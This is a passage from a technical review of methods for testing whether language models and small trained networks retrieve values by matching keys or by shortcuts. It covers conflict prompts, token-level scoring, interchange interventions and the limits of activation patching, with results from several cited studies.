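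Suppose C was always paired with 7 in training, so that matching and a stored association would score equally well. The worked prompt, A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, separates the two because matching gives 3 and the stored association gives 7. An answer of 2, 9 or 1 fits neither and suggests that the model took a value from the wrong pair. Leaving 7 out of the prompt helps because, if the prompt paired F with 7, an answer of 7 could come from memory or from a faulty lookup.

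An answer of 3 is evidence that the model isn't using the stored association, but other shortcuts also give 3 on this prompt. A second prompt distinguishes more of these shortcuts.

| Strategy | Answer to A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C | Answer to A 2 F 9 C 5 D 1 C |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | 3 | 5 |
| Stored association of C with 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Return the second value | 3 | 9 |
| Give the letter's place in the alphabet | 3 | 3 |
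| Return the last value | 1 | 1 |

All five strategies give different answers on the second prompt. But a rule that isn't in the table, such as returning the third value, would also give 5, and a model guessing among the four listed values would give 5 a quarter of the time. The researcher therefore needs many such prompts, with the queried pair in different positions.

### Breaking a regular sequence

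A language model may work out a value from a pattern in the list instead of retrieving it. *DENIAHL* (Dai, Pechi and colleagues, 2024) tests this with lists that follow a rule except at the queried pair. In the paper's example, the keys 1 to 5 have the values 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Changing the 7 to a 6 and asking for key 3 creates a conflict, since retrieval gives 6 and the pattern gives 7.

The test prompts had 100 key-value pairs in JSON format. In the simple numerical pattern, each value was the key times a constant, plus another constant. The complex numerical pattern had runs of five numbers in which each number was double the one before, and every run started a fixed amount higher than the last. In the letter pattern, the value was the key in capitals, so xf was paired with XF. A pair that broke this pattern might be pr with AB. The researchers used 50 lists for each task, varied the position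 of the queried pair, and compared intact lists with lists where the pattern was broken.

Dai and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 7B and GPT-3.5, both now several generations old. GPT-3.5 scored nearly perfectly on most of the tasks. LLaMA-2 made more errors, but when they read its answers to the broken lists, they found that it rarely gave the value the pattern predicted. It did better on broken lists than on intact ones for letters and simple numbers, but slightly worse for the complex pattern.

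These results are good evidence that the pattern didn't override the prompt in LLaMA-2. Whether the model matched keys is less clear, because matching should work equally well on intact and broken lists. The altered value may simply stand out. Dai and colleagues always asked for the value they had altered, so a model could find it by picking the value that doesn't fit the pattern, without using the key. A simple control would be to alter one pair and ask for the value from another. A model that matches keys would return the intact value it was asked for, while a model that picks the odd one out would return the altered value.

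A conflict prompt is also informative only if the model can carry out the rival strategy. If LLaMA-2 couldn't calculate the next value in a sequence, its failure to give that value doesn't show which strategy it would use if it could do both. Removing the queried pair and still asking for its value would test whether the model can continue the pattern.

### Labels and observations

A model may use one strategy at the start of an answer and another for the rest. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, found this in a small transformer with 2.4 million parameters. In their task, each key is a label for a whole time series. A series starts with a random vector of five numbers, and each step multiplies the current vector by a fixed matrix U:

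**x**ᵢ₊₁ = U**x**ᵢ.

U is a random orthogonal matrix, so it rotates or reflects the vector without changing its length. Six consecutive vectors are enough to solve for U and predict the rest of the series exactly.

Each training sequence interleaves segments from up to 25 series. Each segment begins with an opening label for its series and ends with a closing one. When a label recurs, its series continues from where it stopped. The researchers reassign the labels for every training sequence, so the model can't memorize what a label refers to. The label works like a key, but the model has to calculate the next vector rather than copy it from the prompt.

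A test prompt shows ten vectors from each of up to 19 series, then repeats the opening label of one of them and continues that series for another ten vectors. The model predicts each vector from everything before it. Daniels and colleagues considered two hypotheses about how it does this:

- **Label-based recall:** the model uses the label to find the right series, then continues that series.
- **Observation-based recall:** the model ignores the label and works out from the vectors themselves which series has resumed.

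Observation-based recall can't predict the first vector after the label, because at that point only the label identifies the series. Once that vector is visible, the model can use it to identify the series it continues. So on ordinary prompts, both strategies can predict every later vector.

The model's predictions of the second and later vectors improved early in training. Its error on the first vector stayed high until about 15 million training examples for prompts with one series, and closer to 25 million for prompts with five, then fell sharply. A model that had learned to use the label to predict the first vector could also use it to predict the others, so this gap in timing already suggested two mechanisms.

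The researchers then changed the test prompts in three ways.

| Change to the prompt | If the model relies on the label | If the model relies on observations | Result for the first vector | Result for later vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The final label belongs to another series in the prompt | It continues the wrong series | Later predictions stay accurate | Much worse | Almost unchanged |
| All the series reach the same vector just after the final label | It continues the right series | It can't predict the second vector | Accurate | Much worse |
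| The final label is new, but an old series continues | It treats the series as new | Later predictions stay accurate | As for a new series | Accurate at first, worse late in training |

In the first test, the error on the first vector rose sharply at the stage of training when it would normally fall. The model had learned to use the label, and the label was now wrong. The later predictions hardly changed. With two series in the prompt, for example, the error on the second vector was about 0.02 after 20 million training examples, with the right label or the wrong one. (Always answering zero gives an error of about 1 on this scale, and confidently continuing the wrong series gives about 2.)

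In the second test, the first vector after the label is the same for every series, so only the label identifies which one has resumed. The researchers arranged this by choosing one vector and running every series backwards from it, so that all of them would reach it at the same step. With two series, the error on the second vector rose from about 0.01 to nearly 1. Averaging the two possible continuations would give an error of about 0.5, so the model doesn't seem to have done that. It also did badly on the third vector, although the second, by then visible, was enough to identify the series.

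The accurate first prediction in this test is only weak support for label-based recall, though Daniels and colleagues count it as support. Every series in the prompt leads to the same first vector, so a model that ignored the label and continued any of them would also be right. The evidence that the model uses the label to make its first prediction comes from the other two tests.

The third test shows that the label can also affect later predictions. For about the first 30 million training examples, the model ignored the new label and continued the old series correctly from the second vector on. After that its errors rose abruptly, as if it had started treating the series as new. In a fourth test, the researchers paired an old label with a new series. From the second vector on, the model predicted as well as it did with a correct new label, so the old label couldn't make it continue a series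 that the vectors didn't fit.

The label determines the first prediction, while the later ones rely mainly on the observed vectors, so neither hypothesis is right for the whole answer. Daniels and colleagues also searched the network's nearly 33,000 connections for the smallest set that could make each prediction. They found 200 for the first vector and 40 for the second, with none in common. The set of 200 predicted the first vector with an error of 0.01 and the second with an error of 0.64, while the set of 40 had errors of 0.32 and 0.02. They ran the search on a single arrangement of series, using a model from an earlier training run. The results show that separate parts of that network are enough for the two predictions, though the complete network may still combine them.

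### Scoring values of several tokens

The same split can occur when a value has several tokens. Daniels and colleagues looked for it in OLMo-2 7B, a language model with published checkpoints from throughout training. Their prompts gave two examples of translation from English to Spanish, marked only with "X:" and "Y:". Accuracy on the first token of the new translation jumped at around 50,000 training steps, while accuracy on the second was higher and rose more gradually. When they replaced the markers with "English:" and "Spanish:", the gap between the two accuracies disappeared. The model could therefore begin a translation before the jump, but it couldn't yet infer from the examples that the task was translation.

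In key-value retrieval, the first token of the value is the one that requires the key. Suppose a prompt has 32 pairs, and each value is a random string of eight tokens from an alphabet of 64. The researcher scores each token with the correct earlier tokens visible, as in ordinary training. A model that never compares keys can guess the first token by picking a listed value at random. For each later token, it can find a listed value that begins with the tokens already shown and copy the next token.

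| Token of the value | Accuracy without comparing keys |
|---|---|
| First | 4.6% |
| Second | 79% |
| Third | 99.6% |
| Fourth to eighth | Almost 100% |
| Average over all eight | 85% |

The model's failure to match is obvious from the first token but not from the 85% average. If the same model had to write the whole value itself, it would choose a pair at random, copy that pair's value perfectly, and be right 3.1% of the time.

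Scoring only whole values avoids this problem but doesn't distinguish choosing the wrong pair from miscopying the right one. A model that always finds the right pair but miscopies each token 2% of the time gets 85% of whole values right. Its first-token accuracy is 98%, so scoring that token separately shows that the errors come from copying. If many values begin with the same token, as dates might, the researcher should score the first token on which the listed values differ.

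### Two lookups in a row

In some tasks, the answer to one lookup is the query for the next. Suppose a prompt links Anna to Oslo and Oslo to Norway, and also links Ben to Rome and Rome to Italy. The query is Anna and the correct answer is Norway. To answer by matching, a model must retrieve Oslo and then use it as a key, but a shortcut can replace either lookup.

Cheng and colleagues also trained small models on such chains, with a vocabulary of 128 symbols. They varied the training and tested the models on unseen chains in two ways. In the two-way choice, the model only has to rank the correct endpoint above the other chain's endpoint, so guessing scores .500. In the free choice, it must pick the answer from all 128 symbols. The scores are averages over five training runs.

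| Training | Trained chains | Unseen chains, two-way choice | Unseen chains, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One induction circuit, fixed table of chains | 1.000 | .492 | .000 |
| Two circuits, single lookups only | .513 | .488 | .000 |
| Final answers only, from scratch | 1.000 | .508 | .508 |
| Two circuits, fresh chains, both steps | 1.000 | .980 | .977 |

The model with the fixed table had memorised its chains. It was perfect on those, but on new chains it scored at chance in the two-way choice and never named the correct endpoint in free choice. The model trained from scratch on final answers also scored close to .500 in the two-way choice, but its free-choice score was the same, so it almost always named one of the two endpoints in the prompt and picked between them at random.

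Only models trained on both steps, with new links each time, could follow unseen chains. Having two circuits wasn't enough, since a model that had them but was trained only on single lookups scored .488. It had not learned to use the result of one lookup as the query for the next.

Cheng and colleagues also explain why a fixed table discourages a model from learning a reusable circuit. In their simplified analysis, a memory for individual training examples absorbs a share 1/(1 + μ) of the training error, where μ is the penalty for using the memory. This reduces the circuit's training signal to μ/(1 + μ) of what it would otherwise be. If μ is 0.1, the memory absorbs 91% of the error and leaves 9% for the circuit to learn from.

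#### Shortcuts that replace one of the lookups

Two other training schemes left a shortcut for part of the chain. In one, the second link, from city to country, never changed, so Oslo always led to Norway and Rome to Italy. A model could look up Anna's city in the prompt and recall the country from its weights. In the other, partial refreshing, only the queried chain got a new second link. For example, Oslo might now lead to Peru while Rome still led to Italy. The right answer was always the country that contradicted the usual link, so a model could find it without knowing which city went with Anna.

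To identify these shortcuts, the researchers used a grid of four conditions called Familiar, Rebind, ctlA and ctlB. The scores fit a reading in which the grid separately varies whether the queried chain keeps its usual second link and whether the other chain does.

| Condition | Second links in the prompt | Correct answer for Anna | Recall the usual country | Choose the inconsistent country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
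| Familiar | Oslo–Norway, Rome–Italy | Norway | Right | No such country, so a guess |
| Rebind | Oslo–Peru, Rome–Italy | Peru | Wrong | Right |
| ctlA | Oslo–Norway, Rome–Peru | Norway | Right | Wrong |
| ctlB | Oslo–Peru, Rome–Chile | Peru | Wrong | Two such countries, so a guess |

The model trained with stable links scored .980 on Familiar and .987 on ctlA, but .000 on Rebind and ctlB, which is the pattern that the recall shortcut would produce. A score of .000 in a two-way choice means that the model consistently chose the wrong answer.

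The model with partial refreshing scored 1.000 on Rebind, and on that result alone it would have seemed to read both links. On ctlA, where the inconsistent country is the wrong answer, it scored .380, which is worse than guessing. A model that always chose the inconsistent country would have scored zero, so this one must sometimes have used something else.

Cheng and colleagues also blocked the models' access to one of the records. Without the first record, nothing in the prompt connects Anna with Oslo, but the partially refreshed model still scored 1.000, so it can't have been following the chain. The same shortcut in a single lookup would explain LLaMA-2's better scores on broken lists.

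The model with stable links still scored .980 without the second record. That alone doesn't show that it couldn't use the record, because a model that had memorized the usual countries and could also read them from the record would score just as well. But it scored .000 on Rebind, so it didn't follow the record when the record contradicted what it had memorized. Both shortcut models had only one induction circuit, so they may have been unable to do a second lookup. The experiment therefore shows which shortcuts such training rewards, but not whether a model with two circuits would learn them.

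Ordinary text rarely shows whether a model is matching or using a shortcut. Every two-step chain found in a search of 800 passages of web text could be completed by copying a repeated phrase or by some other shortcut. A model can therefore do well on text without learning to chain lookups, so testing this ability requires purpose-built prompts.

### When memory and matching compete

A model that answers 7 when the prompt pairs C with 3 may still be able to match. Suppose C was always paired with 7 in training, but the other letters got new digits in each prompt. The model needed matching for those other letters and could also have memorized that C goes with 7. The wrong answer would then show only that the model used the memorized pair when it conflicted with the prompt.

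To see how this could happen, suppose all ten digits start with a score of zero, matching adds 5 points to the listed value, and the stored association adds 6 points to the digit 7. Language models also use softmax to turn their scores for possible answers into probabilities.

| Query | Probability of 3 | Probability of 7 | Probability of each other digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, which always went with 7 in training | 26.5% | 72.1% | 0.2% |
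| G, which had no usual digit, now paired with 3 | 94.3% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The same matching mechanism fails on C and succeeds on G. Its effect still shows in the probabilities on C, where 3 is 148 times as likely as 2, 9 or 1. If the model couldn't match at all, we would expect 3 to be about as likely as the other listed values. Researchers should therefore record the probabilities of all the listed values, not only the model's first choice.

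Research on factual questions suggests that such competition is common in released language models. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) examines prompts that contradict something the model learned in training. When the task explicitly involved both sources, a Llama model followed the prompt 84.6% of the time for weakly stored facts and 53.8% for strongly stored ones. If the wrong answers came only from an inability to read the prompt, the strength of the stored fact shouldn't matter. The model followed the prompt more than half the time even when the fact was strong, so it could still read the prompt in those cases.

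*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reviews evidence that attention heads that usually promote information from the prompt can switch to promoting memorized information, and vice versa, when the degree of conflict changes slightly. A result from one kind of conflict prompt may therefore not hold for another.

A model can also fail on a conflict prompt because the prompt is unfamiliar. When Daniels and colleagues made all the series meet at one vector, they created a coincidence that random training data would practically never contain. The model's poor predictions may be a reaction to that coincidence rather than evidence that it never uses the label after the first vector. In another of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues continued training a language model with 318 million parameters on chains in varied layouts. It scored 100% on new combinations of symbols in those layouts. When the format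 was new but there was no conflict, it scored 11.7% in an unseen notation and 3.3% in ordinary prose.

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) offers a way to control for this. It adapts the Stroop test from psychology, in which people see a colour word printed in a different colour and name the colour of the ink. The paper gives one word a new meaning in the prompt and keeps both the correct answer and the familiar wrong answer unchanged between the conflict condition and a neutral one. A comparable set of prompts for key-value retrieval would look like this.

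| Condition | Prompt | Correct answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C | 3 | Matching against the stored association of C with 7 |
| Neutral | A 2 G 3 F 9 D 1 G | 3 | Matching in the same layout, with no stored association |
| Unqueried conflict | A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 F | 9 | Whether the unfamiliar pair C 3 disrupts other lookups |

If the model fails only in the conflict condition, the best explanation is that the stored association overrides a working lookup, since success in the other conditions rules out the layout and the mere presence of an unfamiliar pair. To test this, the researcher could train several models in which C goes with 7 in 50%, 80% or 95% of training prompts. If memory is competing with matching, the probability of 7 on the conflict prompt should rise with that share, while accuracy on the neutral prompt stays high. If a model also fails on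 the neutral prompt, it probably hasn't learned to match in that layout, because competition with memory can't explain that failure.

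## Intervening inside small trained models

Conflict prompts can show that a model matches keys, but not how, and two models with nearly the same score can do it differently. Arora and colleagues trained two such models on lists of 32 pairs. A narrow version of Based, an architecture that combines short convolutions with a simplified form of attention, gave the correct value an average probability of 92.0%, and a wider Mamba model gave it 90.3%. Halfway through the network, Based held the information needed for the answer at the position of the correct value, where an induction circuit would put it, while Mamba had already finished the lookup.

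The researchers found this difference with interchange interventions, which replace an activation inside the model, such as the vector at one position after a given layer, with the activation from another input. If the output changes as a hypothesis predicts, that is evidence that the model uses the activation as the hypothesis describes.

### An intervention on the worked prompt

Suppose a two-layer model answers the worked prompt, A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, with 3. To find out where it connects C with 3, a researcher can take these steps:

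1. Run the model on the original prompt and save the vectors that the first layer passes to the second.
2. Corrupt the queried key by changing the first C to G. The prompt is now A 2 G 3 F 9 D 1 C, which no longer connects C with 3, so the probability of 3 should fall.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the vector at one position with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the probability of 3 recovers.

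The researcher repeats steps 3 and 4 for the key, the value and the query.

| Restored position | What the saved vector contains | What recovery suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the key) | The letter C | The second layer does the whole lookup |
| 4 (the value) | The digit 3 and, in an induction circuit, the mark C | The first layer marks the value and the second finds the mark |
| 9 (the query) | The letter C and, if the model has already found it, the answer 3 | The first layer does the whole lookup |

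In a model with a standard induction circuit, only restoring position 4 works. Restoring position 3 brings back the letter C but fails because the second layer compares the query with the marks, and position 4 still has the mark G. Restoring position 9 changes nothing because the first layer produces the same vector there for both prompts.

A convenient measure of the effect is

recovery = (restored − corrupted) / (original − corrupted).

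If the original probability of 3 is 90%, corruption lowers it to 5% and restoration raises it to 73%, the recovery is 80%.

The fall in step 2 is the evidence against shortcuts. A model with a stored association between C and 3 would still answer 3 after the change to G, because the query is still C. So would a model that always returns the second value. The restoration helps show where the model connects the key with its value.

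This corruption leaves the query without a matching key, which never happens in training, so a model that uses a shortcut might also fail. Swapping C and F in the list avoids this problem because the query still has a match, and the swap should change the answer to 9.

### Seven architectures on the same task

Arora and colleagues trained two-layer models of seven architectures on 100,032 prompts, each with 32 pairs from a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols, and tested them on 320 prompts. They varied the models' width (the number of values in each vector) from 16 to 256 and tried a range of learning rates. The table gives the average probability of the correct value, in per cent, at each architecture's best width.

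| Architecture | Original | Corrupted key | Key restored | Value restored | Query restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (a transformer) | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.9 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 98.9 | 8.2 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 85.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 85.3 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

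The transformer and Based recover completely when the researchers restore the value position, and hardly at all otherwise. Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena recover completely when the researchers restore the query position, so their first layer has already done the lookup. When Hyena does find the answer, the answer depends on the key and is available at the same point in the network as in Mamba, so Hyena's low score doesn't mean that it uses a different strategy.

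BaseConv, which uses only convolutions, scores almost the same with the wrong key as with the right one. Its 8.5% accuracy is above the 3.1% expected from guessing uniformly among the 32 listed values, but the key can't explain much of that difference. The prompts may contain some other weak cue, or the score may be high by chance because the test set is small.

A recovery percentage means little unless the original effect was large. In H3, restoring the key position brings the probability of the correct answer from 1.0% back to 1.8%, which counts as 100% recovery even though the model had barely learned the task.

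Models with the same architecture can also do the lookup in different places. In the Mamba model of width 32, restoring the key position raised the probability from 3.2% to 70.9%, close to the original 74.4%, and restoring the query position had almost no effect. This model did its lookup in the second layer, so one trained Mamba isn't enough to show how Mamba models retrieve in general.

Single-layer models provide an independent check. If Mamba does the whole lookup in one layer, removing the other layer should do little harm. At width 256, a one-layer Mamba got 96.3% of the answers right, compared with 91.3% for the two-layer model. One-layer versions of the transformer and Based both failed to learn the task.

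Because of a configuration mistake, Arora and colleagues had given all the architectures position embeddings, so they also trained models without them. Without the embeddings, the widest transformer's accuracy fell from 100% to 5.6%. This fits the induction circuit, because the earlier head needs position information to find the token immediately before each value.

### What short convolutions do

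Mamba and Based both contain short convolutions. Those in Mamba normally cover four tokens, including the current one. Mamba failed on the task when Arora and colleagues removed the convolution or reduced its width to one, so that it no longer included any earlier token. A width of two was enough for Mamba to succeed. Based also failed when they replaced its short convolutions with long ones.

In Based, the convolution acts as the previous-token head, marking each value with its key. The researchers expected the same in Mamba, so they corrupted the key and restored the convolution's output at the value position. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned a useful amount, the information had instead moved to the next key. In the worked prompt, that would be position 5, which holds F. A convolution of width four covers positions 2 to 5, so it can combine C and 3 at position 5. The rest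 of the layer can then retrieve the pair from there.

A convolution of width two covers only 3 and F at position 5, so it can't combine C and 3 there, though it could at position 4. Mamba models with narrower convolutions therefore probably use a slightly different mechanism, though they also learn the task.

It is less certain whether Mamba needs the convolution. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* cites work by Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) in which better learning rates recovered much of Mamba's recall without it. The paper's own experiments on a one-layer version of Mamba-2 suggest that the convolution does matter. With 32 pairs, the model scored 59% with the convolution and 15% without it, and the best of three learning rates raised the lower score only to 17%. But that version had about 29,000 parameters and trained less well than the official one, so these results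 don't settle the question.

### Keys and values that aren't adjacent

In the standard task, a model can connect every value with its key by looking one token back. Real text is less regular. For example, "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by" should be completed with "John", but the number of words between a person and a dish could easily change. Arora and colleagues therefore designed Associative Treecall, in which the distance between key and value varies.

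A random grammar generates each Treecall string by repeatedly replacing symbols with groups of up to five others. The last symbol in a group is the parent of the others. After the string, the query repeats one of the symbols, and the correct answer is its parent. The strings use only 20 different symbols, so symbols recur, and the rightmost occurrence of the queried symbol in the string determines the answer.

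Mamba matched or outperformed the other architectures on this task. The interventions gave broadly the same results as before. The transformer and Based recovered mainly at the value position, while Mamba, DeltaNet, Hyena and H3 recovered mainly at the key or query position. BaseConv, which had failed on the standard task, learned to retrieve on this one and recovered mostly at the value position.

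Mamba without its convolutions also behaved differently on Treecall. It still learned the task, scoring 93.4% at width 256, slightly above Based. Restoring the value position now recovered most of its performance, so it had learned a two-layer mechanism like the transformer's. Mamba's architecture could support this mechanism, but training produced it only on Treecall and only without the convolutions.

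However, a high score on Treecall is weaker evidence of matching than a high score on random pairs. The grammar makes some parents more likely than others for a given symbol, so a model can partly rely on memory. Even with a corrupted key, the models gave the correct answer a probability well above zero. A one-layer transformer, which couldn't do the standard task, got 75% of Treecall queries right.

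To see how much the models had memorised, the researchers held back 20% of the possible query-answer combinations from training. The widest transformer scored 95.6% on familiar combinations and 68.1% on new ones. In most architectures, the interventions gave similar results for both groups. The exception was BaseConv, which used the value position on familiar combinations but much less on new ones, so its circuit didn't generalise reliably.

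### Matching without an induction head

Matching is a function that a model can implement in more than one way. The induction circuit, which marks the value in one layer and finds the mark in another, is one of them. A model can also match without these steps, and even without attention.

Mamba's answer depends on the key, and its convolution brings each key together with its value before the lookup. A search for a standard induction circuit would still find nothing at the value position between Mamba's layers, which could easily be mistaken for evidence of a shortcut. Arora and colleagues first call Mamba's mechanism direct retrieval, to distinguish it from induction. After examining the inside of the layer, they conclude that Mamba does perform induction in a broader sense, since it also associates each key with its value before retrieving.

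Theory supports the wider definition. *State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (2024) proves that state space models with feed-forward layers can solve associative recall for every valid input. The theorem covers what such models can represent, so it doesn't guarantee that training will find the solution.

A missing induction head is therefore poor evidence that a model uses a shortcut. A more direct test is to change which key matches the query and check whether the model's answer changes to that key's value.

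### Disrupting and restoring the source key

The vector at the value position contains both the mark and the value, so restoring the whole vector can't show which part of the lookup depends on it. Cheng and colleagues separated the effects of the mark and the value. Most of their models were hybrids, with one or more local layers that prepared the input for an attention layer. The local layers were either recurrent or limited to attending to a short window of recent tokens.

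The attention layer turns the vector at each position into an attention key, used for comparison, and an attention value, used for copying. Cheng and colleagues call the attention key at the position of the correct value the source key. In the worked prompt, the source key is at position 4, which holds the digit 3, and it should carry information about the letter C.

The researchers first disrupted the information about the preceding token. For the prompt C 3 F 9 C, this would mean changing the C before the 3 in a second prompt, saving what the local layer adds at the position of the 3, and inserting that into the original run. They scaled the inserted vector to the same overall size as the one it replaced. Then, with the disruption still in place, they restored only the source key inside the attention layer.

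For most models, they measured how far the correct value's score exceeded a distractor's. A drop of 4.42 in this margin, as in the first row below, divides the odds of the correct value against the distractor by 83. For the sliding-window models, they measured the increase in loss instead.

| Model | Effect of disruption | Regained with the source key | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small recurrent hybrid, one local layer | 4.42 | 4.42 | 100.0% |
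| Small recurrent hybrid, three local layers | 6.49 | 6.37 | 98.2% |
| Recurrent hybrid, 79 million parameters | 2.71 | 2.68 | 98.9% |
| Recurrent hybrid, 318 million parameters | 2.22 | 1.84 | 83.1% |
| Sliding-window hybrid, window of 2 | 1.29 | 1.30 | 100.2% |
| Sliding-window hybrid, window of 8 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 100.5% |

In another test on recurrent hybrids of the two larger sizes, the margins in favor of the correct value were 2.54 and 2.22 on intact prompts, so the disruption removed nearly all of that preference. Restoring one attention key brought back most or all of it, and a released Qwen model gave a similar result.

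The 83% figure is less straightforward than the others because it adds the gains from two attention layers, 1.33 and 0.51, which the researchers restored separately after a single disruption. Restoring both at once might give a different total. A separate test with a single attention layer in the same model gave 80.5% recovery.

Restoring the attention value at the same position had almost no effect. In the first small model, it regained 0.12 of the 4.42 points. This is a strong control because the disruption changes the vector from which the model computes both the attention key and value. The preceding token's influence must therefore act through the comparison. Restoring an attention key at an unrelated position didn't help either, and it made the margin worse in the small models.

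Restoring the query also had no effect in the small models, but this result is less informative. The disruption was at the position of the value, so the query had probably not changed, and replacing it with an identical copy couldn't have made a difference.

#### When the preceding token isn't enough

The source key can contain more than the preceding token. In the records "Anna chose Oslo" and "Ben chose Rome", "chose" comes before both cities, so the model needs the name to tell them apart. Cheng and colleagues trained a small model on prompts with this kind of ambiguity and varied how many earlier tokens the local layer could use.

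When the name was outside the local layer's range, accuracy was about 50%, as expected from guessing between the two records that otherwise fit. When the name was within range, accuracy was 100%, but blocking the connection to it lowered accuracy to 50%. Restoring the source keys brought accuracy back to 100%, while restoring the attention values left it at about 50%. The same interface can therefore match a key made of several parts if earlier layers collect them.

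### High recall without a cross-layer circuit

Cheng and colleagues also found a case where the score does not reveal that the induction circuit is missing. They trained small hybrids with one recurrent layer and one attention layer. To retrieve a value, the recurrent layer can either mark the values for the attention layer to find, or store the pairs in its own memory and read out the answer when the query arrives.

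The researchers varied how long the memory lasted and how strongly it contributed to the output. They then disrupted each route separately and measured how much the margin fell.

| Recurrent memory | Recall | Effect of disrupting the marks | Effect of disrupting the memory readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest setting | 93.0% | 7.07 | 0.00 |
| Strongest setting | 97.7% | 0.00 | 24.67 |

Recall is the share of prompts on which the correct value scored higher than the distractor, so guessing would give 50%. The models with the strongest memory did slightly better than those with the weakest, but they didn't use the marks at all. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might conclude that they had a well-developed induction circuit.

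At one intermediate setting, average recall was only 77% and varied widely between training runs. The two routes seemed to interfere with each other because both depend on the same short convolution. The convolution must emphasise the preceding token to build a mark, but the recurrent memory often benefits more from the current token. At an intermediate setting, preventing the memory's use of the convolution from working against mark-building roughly doubled the effect of the marks, and recall rose from 80% to 95%. Giving the routes separate parameters raised recall to 96%.

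The strong-memory models may still be matching, since reading from a recurrent memory can involve comparing the query with stored keys. Disrupting the readout shows that the answer passes through it, but not how the model selected that answer. To find out, a researcher could swap two keys in the prompt and check whether the memory readout then gives the other value.

### What a successful intervention leaves open

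#### Attention patterns and interventions

Attention weights, including the circuit scores in Gaussian Match-and-Copy, show which positions a head reads from, but not whether the answer depends on what the head reads. Cheng and colleagues compared weights with interventions in eight combinations of model, training run and attention layer. In all eight, the same head mattered most for matching and copying, but it wasn't always the head with the largest attention weight on the correct position. Attention patterns are good for finding candidate heads, but testing them requires an intervention.

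#### Sufficient and necessary activations

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of activation patching. In one, a researcher restores an original activation in a corrupted run. If the answer returns, that activation is enough to bring it back under those conditions. In the other, the researcher inserts a corrupted activation into an otherwise intact run. If the answer disappears, the model needed the original activation.

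The two experiments can give different results. Suppose a hybrid can answer either from marks or from its recurrent memory. Corrupting the marks alone may have no effect, because the memory still supplies the answer. Yet restoring the marks in a fully corrupted run may bring the answer back. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that such a result identifies one sufficient mechanism, and that others may work equally well.

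Some networks also have backup components that become active when the usual ones fail. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup replaced about 70% of the lost effect, so a researcher who disabled the main component would measure only about 30% of its normal contribution.

The result also depends on which tokens differ between the two prompts, so a researcher should report exactly which ones changed. If only the key in the list changes, restoring the mark at position 4 is enough, because the query still contains C. If the query changes as well, restoring that mark alone should fail, even though the model uses the same circuit.

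An intervention is more convincing when it produces a specific new answer. Cheng and colleagues did this with the two-step chains described earlier, such as Anna to Oslo to Norway and Ben to Rome to Italy. They took the first lookup's result from a prompt with the first links swapped, then inserted it at the query position. The model then named the other chain's endpoint on 91.2% of prompts, compared with 0.4% when they inserted activations at the positions of the records. General damage to the network would be unlikely to produce the predicted answer so often.

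#### Unnatural activations

An intervention can create a state that no real prompt would produce. In the worked example, restoring position 4 leaves G at position 3 but the mark C at position 4. This is probably harmless if the second layer reads only the mark, but a more complicated model might react to the inconsistency.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common intervention methods regularly produce activations outside their natural range. In their example, the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Such a divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate a pathway that the model never normally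 uses.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how a search for a meaningful direction within an activation can find a misleading one. One part of the direction may differ between the prompts but have no effect on the output, while another part affects the output but normally stays constant. Replacing the activation along the combined direction can produce the expected answer, although neither part produces that answer when the model runs normally.

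Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted extra pathways in four language models to test this danger. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, so they could switch them off and see which successful interventions had depended on them. On a pronoun task, they searched automatically for directions that would produce the desired answer. With planted pathways that pushed individual units outside their usual range, 81% to 100% of the search's successes relied mainly on those pathways.

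Measuring how far an altered activation was from natural ones didn't identify the false successes. On the pronoun task, false successes were often closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. A better test limited the later units to their normal ranges and measured how much of the answer disappeared. This test worked well when the planted pathway produced unusual activity in single units, but much less reliably when only the combination of activities was unusual.

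Liu and Chen didn't study key-value retrieval. Arora and colleagues also copied complete activations from real prompts rather than searching for a direction that gave the right answer, which leaves less room for this kind of error. The source-key experiments rescaled the inserted vectors, but the results pointed to the same layers and heads without rescaling.

#### Other pair counts

Arora and colleagues ran their key-value experiments only on lists of 32 pairs, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results apply to the kind of prompts used in the experiment. A hybrid model might answer from its recurrent memory when there are 4 pairs and switch to attention when there are 64, too many to fit in that memory. Its accuracy could stay at 100% throughout and so not reveal the switch.

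A researcher could detect this by repeating the intervention at each pair count and for queried pairs in different parts of the list. If restoring the query position works at 4 pairs and restoring the value position works at 64, the model retrieves the answer differently at the two lengths. At counts where the model rarely finds the answer, the correct answer may have too little probability for the intervention to recover. Limiting the analysis to correct answers would help, although some of those answers will be lucky guesses on long lists where the model mostly fails.

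## What the task shows about released language models

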